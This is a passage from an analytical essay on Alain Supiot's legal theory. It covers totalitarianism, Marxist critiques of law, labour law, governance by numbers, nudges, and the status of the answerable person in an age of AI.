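His chief example is racial biology. The Hitler Youth manual promised legislation in line with "the verdicts of genetics", and Hitler called the State merely a means of conserving the race. Citizens were supposed to guess what the Führer wanted, which mattered more than any published rule. Soviet Marxists appealed to laws of history that would lead to a society without law, and meanwhile treated legal guarantees as bourgeois obstacles. For Supiot, faith in market forces belongs in the same series. He finds biological thinking there too, because the economist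 Friedrich Hayek thought competition selects the fittest rules much as nature selects organisms. In the 2000 article, Supiot even called natural selection by the market the modern variant of totalitarian ideology.

The comparison with Nazi biology is far too strong. Cooter and Ulen separate the prediction that higher fines will reduce speeding from the judgement that higher fines are worth having, and a legislator can accept the first and reject the second. Nobody could treat Nazi biology as advice to accept or reject. Supiot's comparison with Marxism is better when he limits it to method. Economists now explain the rule against duress by the need for free choice, and the rules on mistake by the need for well-informed markets, much as Marxists looked for an economic cause behind each rule. Supiot remarks that Marxists did this to condemn the law, while the fit between legal rules and economic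 needs fills the economists with "infinite wonder".

Supiot takes a more precise test from Arendt's account of the killing of the legal person in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). An ordinary criminal remains a legal person, because a court punishes him for something he did and his sentence has limits. The Nazis placed whole groups outside the law's protection and imprisoned people who had done nothing, so no act of theirs could explain or end their punishment. Supiot concludes that legal personality comes before any particular right. Without it, a human being becomes an "accounting unit, like cattle", as *Homo Juridicus* puts it in a phrase quoted by New Left Review.

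The test exposes a weakness in one version of law and economics. An economist adds up gains and losses to persons, and cannot use the total to decide who counts as a person. Posner tried for a time to make the growth of wealth a general theory of justice. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981) he accepted that, on this theory, someone born with a mental disability who could not produce enough to live on would have no right to support. He later conceded that wealth was an incomplete guide. Supiot's charge therefore applies to economists who treat efficiency as a complete account of justice, but not to those who only predict what a rule will do.

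Arendt's history also raises a difficulty for Supiot, because German officials did much of this work by law. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took citizenship from Jews, and judges enforced the laws. In the 2013 article, Supiot replies that the regime had no real constitution beyond the emergency decree of February 1933, which suspended basic rights, and that lawyers who call such a system law can no longer tell reason from madness. But if bad law does not count as law, the claim that law protects people becomes true by definition, and nobody can test it.

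### Law as a weapon

Krever shares Supiot's dislike of the economists but doubts that law is the cure. He notes that Supiot credits law itself with making factories bearable, when in fact workers won limits on the working day through long struggles with employers, many of them outside the courts and parliaments. A different balance of power between the two sides would have produced different laws, and still could. Krever adds that the post-war protections eased the effects of the inequality between employer and worker without removing it.

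He is equally sceptical of Supiot's hope that the world's peoples will interpret rights together, since some will have more influence than others. By his count, the World Bank was involved in almost 2,500 projects to reform courts and justice systems. Most dealt with private property and market contracts, and only a few helped people gain access to justice. The Bank's *Doing Business* reports gave countries high marks for securing property and low ones for protecting workers. The Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data. The beneficiaries of such reforms get the courts and guarantees that Supiot values, so more law alone would not help everyone else.

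According to Krever, Supiot treats this line of criticism as a step towards totalitarianism, arguing that Marxists reduce law to an instrument of force. Krever thinks this is unfair, as does Robert Knox, who reviewed the book for the journal *Historical Materialism* in 2009. Knox disputes Supiot's reading of Marxism but recommends the book to anyone interested in the direction law is taking under advanced capitalism.

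In his main work, published in 1924, the Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis argued that people can exchange goods only if each recognises the other as an owner with a will of his own. In his view, the legal subject is therefore the form people take on when they meet as buyers and sellers. This is very close to Supiot's claim that markets presuppose persons. But Pashukanis concluded that the legal subject would disappear along with the market, whereas Supiot thinks people cannot live together safely without the legal subject.

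Marx is hard to place on either side. Tomlins points out in *Past Prescient* that the mature Marx and Engels never studied law directly, so any Marxist theory of law has to be reconstructed from fragments. *Giving Marx's Critique of Law a Fair Trial* (2024), a review article on a book by Igor Shoikhedbrod, supports the view that Marx wanted a communist society to keep the advances secured by the rule of law. Supiot's warning fits Soviet practice much better than it fits Marx. *Commodity exchange is nine-tenths of the law*, in Marxist Left Review, recounts that Stalin's police arrested Pashukanis in 1937 and that the State, which he had served for almost twenty years, executed him.

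The English historian E. P. Thompson, a Marxist, offered a way through this dispute in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). He studied the Black Act of 1723, under which landowners could have men hanged for stealing deer or cutting down young trees. He was sure that the rich had made this law for themselves. But rulers who justify their power by law have to appear to obey it, and Thompson concluded that this sometimes stopped them from doing as they liked. Supiot similarly writes that colonised peoples turned the weapons of law against their colonisers to win equal treatment. Law did restrain power there, as he says, but only after the same legal systems had kept those peoples unequal for generations, and only once they had organised to demand something better.

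## Technique, machines and the programmable person

In the fourth chapter of *Homo Juridicus*, Supiot turns from the power of rulers and employers over people to the power of machines. His view that law makes other techniques bearable rests mainly on labour law, beginning with the first laws on factory hours, which protected women and children. In *Labour law and debt of life* (Supiot, 2026), an award acceptance speech he gave in Bangkok in June 2025, he explains why the market could not set such limits. Markets work over short periods, while bringing up a worker takes many years, and a mill owner who wore out one child could hire another.

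These laws relied on the factory gate and the clock, which portable computers and telephones have made less useful. Gagnon explains that employees who can work anywhere and at any hour no longer form a group, so they are harder to protect collectively. Moullier adds that the same devices let an employer check on them anywhere. Supiot replies with a play on the French for "anywhere", *n'importe où*, which literally means "it doesn't matter where". He writes that law should be used to counter that it does matter where, and when.

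In February 2004, the year before the book appeared, France's Cour de cassation held that an ambulance driver was not at fault for failing to answer his own mobile phone outside working hours. His employer had dismissed him for it. A statute of 2016 went further and created a "right to disconnect", but it set no hours. Larger companies must negotiate the details with their staff, and if they cannot agree, the employer draws up a charter. Supiot had criticised the bill that May in an interview with the news site Mediapart, which ran it under a headline about a race to the lowest social standards.

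Employees may also value some of the freedom that the new machines bring. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in an experiment with 1,612 staff at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, letting people work from home two days a week cut resignations by a third and did not harm their performance. Where they worked clearly mattered to them, as Supiot would expect, but a humane rule would leave part of that choice to the employee.

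### From rules to targets

Supiot thinks that people in each age base their picture of society on their machines. In the 2022 interview, he says people in the early industrial world saw it as a vast clock with human beings as its gears. In the digital world, the picture comes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. The standard example is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off without anyone giving an order.

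The fifth chapter of *Homo Juridicus* applies this picture to government. In Gagnon's summary, networks replace institutions. A network has several centres, and its parts are autonomous but all connected to one another. Institutions such as the State or the old-fashioned company gave their members a lasting place, whereas people in a network exchange messages and make contracts for as long as these are useful.

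French has two verbs where English usually has one. *Réglementer* means to lay down a rule from outside, in the name of some value. *Réguler* means to keep adjusting towards a result, as a thermostat does. A rule that nobody may work more than 48 hours a week forbids one thing and leaves people free to arrange the rest. A target instead sets a result to be reached. In 2000, for example, the European Union aimed to have 70 per cent of working-age people in work by 2010. Its statisticians counted anyone who had worked for one hour in the week, so a government could move closer to the target by encouraging very short jobs. Supiot similarly complains, in a passage quoted by Moullier, that competition law "knows only the circulation of products and ignores the fate of people".

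Supiot sees the mathematician Condorcet as a forerunner of this style of government. Condorcet attacked Montesquieu for taking so much interest in how laws differ between countries. He thought a good law must be good for everyone, just as a mathematical proposition is true for everyone. Supiot says that Montesquieu was right but that Condorcet won. This is harsh on Condorcet, because a standard that ignores local differences can also protect people from their neighbours. He used the same kind of reasoning to condemn slavery in 1781 and to demand votes for women in 1790, when custom was against him on both.

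### Who answers in a network

Supiot's main objection to government by feedback concerns responsibility. In a passage that Gagnon quotes, he writes that someone can be responsible only if others can attribute an act to a point that is "the cause of effects without itself being the effect of a cause". This point is the legal subject, who originates words and actions and has to answer for them. If actions are only reactions to incoming signals, the subject may dissolve into the network, leaving nobody to answer for those actions.

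Supiot's definition is implausible if taken literally, because everything people do has causes. A motorist who drives through a red light may have slept badly after a quarrel. But a court asks only whether he was capable of stopping, and if he was, it attributes the offence to him without tracing the causes of his decision. Kelsen thought that law treats people as free because it attributes acts to them, without first having to prove that their will has no causes. Supiot's definition makes better sense as a convention of this kind, which also fits his view that persons are constructions of law.

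Lawyers have already looked for ways to restore such a point. Gagnon mentions traceability, which lets an investigator follow a defective product back to its source, and French rules that tie an electronic text to its author. Under a law of March 2000, an electronic document counts as written evidence only if the person it comes from can be identified.

International supply chains are a harder case. In Bangkok, Supiot complained that large companies had escaped responsibility for the chains they control. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, more than 1,100 people died, most of them workers who made clothes for foreign brands. Several brands said they had not known their orders were being sewn there. France responded in 2017 with a law requiring its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors.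 Victims can sue a company if its failure to do so contributed to the harm.

The French law shows that a legislature can assign responsibility within a network. But it does this by requiring risk maps, monitoring and regular reports, which are the methods Supiot distrusts. His contrast between rules and regulation is therefore less sharp in practice than in the book. Much depends on whether a court can hold a named company to what it has reported.

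### Clockwork and software

In his later work, Supiot applies the two machine images to the individual worker. He starts from the idea that work helps to make people rational. A cathedral, a clean room and a roast chicken all begin as pictures in somebody's head, and by trying to produce them that person learns what is possible. Supiot quotes the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that through work reason takes hold of the world and masters the "mad imagination". This extends the argument of *Homo Juridicus*, where children learn the same lesson from language and their place in a family. It also gives him a test for any way of organising work, since workers can learn from it only if they are allowed to think and can see the results of their thinking.

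Taylorism fails the first half of this test. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described how he had raised one labourer's output from about 12 tons of pig iron a day to 47. A supervisor told the labourer when to lift, walk and rest, and the labourer was not to answer back. Historians have shown that Taylor embellished the story, but it still conveys his ideal. Managers did the thinking, and the worker moved like part of a clock. Supiot calls this dehumanisation by the denial of thought.

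Supiot argues that governance by numbers fails the second half. Managers now want employees to use their initiative, and according to Gagnon they set objectives for the person and no longer prescribe each movement. Employees have to adopt the company's aims as their own and take the blame if they miss them. Gagnon cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's image of employees who no longer need an overseer with a whip because they whip themselves. Supiot compares such a worker to software that executes a numerical goal, whether or not the goal has anything to do with the job, and he calls this dehumanisation by the denial of reality.

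The American bank Wells Fargo is a good example of how targets can distort work. Its managers pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, at one time aiming for eight. Staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, which made it look as though customers were buying more. When regulators fined the bank in 2016, about two million accounts were suspect. The bank had already dismissed about 5,300 employees by then, but its former chief executive did not accept a personal fine and a lifetime ban from banking until 2020.

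Supiot says that governance by numbers was bound to meet a "catastrophic limit", and gives the example of hospitals, which he says reached it during the Covid-19 pandemic. He does not explain how, but hospital funding is a plausible cause. Since 2004 the French State has paid hospitals largely per treatment, so they earn nothing from keeping a bed empty in case of an epidemic.

Evidence from England is more mixed than his account suggests. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that some ambulance services, which had to reach urgent cases within eight minutes, had recorded slower journeys as faster ones. But Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, where managers did not face the same penalties, and concluded in 2008 that the English targets had actually shortened waits for hospital treatment. Numbers can be misleading, as Supiot says, but people can also use them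 to expose failures that nobody previously had to answer for.

Supiot has used the image of the computer for years. In March 2010, the trade magazine *Entreprise & Carrières* published an interview with him titled "Les hommes ne sont pas des ordinateurs programmables" (people are not programmable computers). *Marianne* followed in October 2019 with "L'emprise de l'imaginaire numérique" (the hold of the digital imagination), and the Brussels newspaper *L'Écho* in May 2024 with "Les ordinateurs bipèdes" (bipedal computers). Editors often choose such titles, but the last phrase is certainly his. In the Bangkok speech, he says that Taylorism treated workers like "decerebrate cogs" and that governance by numbers treats them like "bipedal computers".

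The sequence from clock to computer is a little too tidy. A warehouse worker whose scanner shows each step and counts the seconds is treated as both a cog and a computer. The speech also quotes Hayek, who compared a government's proper role in the market to oiling a clockwork. The clock image therefore survives in the economic theory that Supiot holds partly responsible for the computer image.

Supiot also has personal reasons for disliking management by numbers. He founded an institute for advanced study in Nantes in 2008, and he accuses the State of cutting off the institute's funding and trying to make it conform to a managerial model of research.

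### Nudges

In the same interview, he accuses governments, as well as employers, of programming people. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing the economic incentives much. Supiot sees nudges as a revival of scientism that would manage people "like Pavlov's dogs" so that they conform to the existing order without asking whether it is just. Law, by contrast, sets the conditions under which people exercise their freedom.

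The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous in *Nudge* (2008), have a good answer to the first part of this. Somebody has to decide where the food goes in a school cafeteria, and children will take more of whatever comes first. No arrangement is neutral, so the person in charge may as well put the fruit first, which is better for the children, who can still walk on to the cakes. Thaler and Sunstein add that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

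Retirement saving is their best-known case. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that, at one large American company, 49 per cent of recently hired employees had joined the pension plan when they had to sign up for it, compared with 86 per cent when the company enrolled new staff automatically and let them leave. Most people say they want to save for old age, and the new default helped them do it. But many stayed at the default contribution of 3 per cent of pay, which was less than some of them would probably have chosen.

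Supiot holds that every choice takes place within rules and meanings that others have set, so he could not reply that people should face choices that nobody has framed. He would more likely distinguish a statute, which is addressed to people who can read it, argue about it and disobey it at the risk of a penalty, from a default, which works on people who do nothing. This reply is an inference from his general position. One weakness is that defaults do not depend on secrecy. George Loewenstein and colleagues reported in 2015 that a default on a sample form about end-of-life care influenced people's answers even when they were told about it. Other nudges, such as a reminder to renew a licence, give people information that they can use, so Pavlov's dogs are a poor comparison for these.

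The second part of Supiot's charge, that nudges leave the justice of the existing order unexamined, is stronger, and pensions are a good example. Automatic enrolment assumes that workers should provide for old age by investing in financial markets. In the Bangkok speech, Supiot defends the pay-as-you-go system, in which current workers support the retired and will later depend on their own successors. He argues that pension funds set the generations against each other, because a fund gains when companies give more of their earnings to shareholders and less to staff. An official who adjusts the default contribution never has to ask whether pensions should depend on financial markets. A parliament can raise that question, and it can also decide to use nudges. Britain's Parliament made automatic enrolment compulsory for employers through the Pensions Act of 2008, so voters knew whom to hold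 responsible.

Supiot sees China as the leader in this kind of government because of its "social credit" system, which he connects with the country's institutional history and the influence of Taoism. Some local schemes resemble his description. The city of Rongcheng, for example, gave each resident 1,000 points and then added or subtracted points for their conduct. But much of social credit consists of blacklists, and the best-known one bars people from flights and high-speed trains if they have defied a court judgment. This penalty for breaking a legal duty has little in common with nudging people by moving the fruit in a cafeteria.

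### Artificial intelligence and the answerable person

Supiot rarely mentions artificial intelligence by name in the interview and the speech. In 2022 he talks about software, cybernetics and the digital revolution. In Bangkok he names AI only in a footnote, in the title of a book by Jean Lassègue and Giuseppe Longo. He comes closest to the subject when he asks that the "so-called 'intelligence'" of machines serve human intelligence "and not the other way around". He adds that workers should be free to refuse tasks likely to harm the human mind or the environment. *Le travail au XXIe siècle* (2019), a volume he edited for the centenary of the International Labour Organization, has a chapter on the limits of AI at work, but Stéphane Mallat wrote it.

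Supiot made a stronger claim in the 2000 article, where he argued that employers need more skilled workers as technology advances. He called their work "exclusively human" and said that no machine could do it. That is no longer true. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Professionals still did better on most of the projects, but Supiot had said that no machine could do skilled work at all.

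The mistake does limited damage to the article. Supiot used the remark to strengthen a point he had already made, that labour cannot be separated from the person who performs it, and this is as true of a porter as of an engineer. The practical consequences could be more serious. Labour law protects people mostly through their jobs, so if employers need fewer workers, fewer people will have a contract that gives them its protections. Workers will also have less bargaining power, which matters a great deal if Krever is right that they won those protections by struggle. Supiot has long been interested in one possible remedy, a social status that belongs to the worker as a person and continues between jobs. He discussed it in a 2015 interview with *Le Droit ouvrier*.

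Supiot's objection to treating people as "bipedal computers" concerns how employers and governments ought to treat people, so it would stand even if machines outperformed human beings at every task. A lawyer whose software drafts better contracts than she does can still make a promise and answer for breaking it, and her employer still owes her reasons as well as instructions. A critic would have to argue that people are better off when others steer them well than when others hold them accountable.

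The English philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a reason to doubt that anyone could live by that alternative. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) he contrasted the resentment and gratitude people feel towards one another with an "objective" attitude, which sees a person as something to manage, cure or train. Doctors and parents need the objective attitude at times, but Strawson thought that nobody could maintain it towards everyone without losing ordinary human relationships. His argument supports Supiot's conclusion without relying on a guarantor. If it is sound, people treat one another as answerable because of how they live together, and would probably continue to do so even if they no longer believed that anything guaranteed the law.
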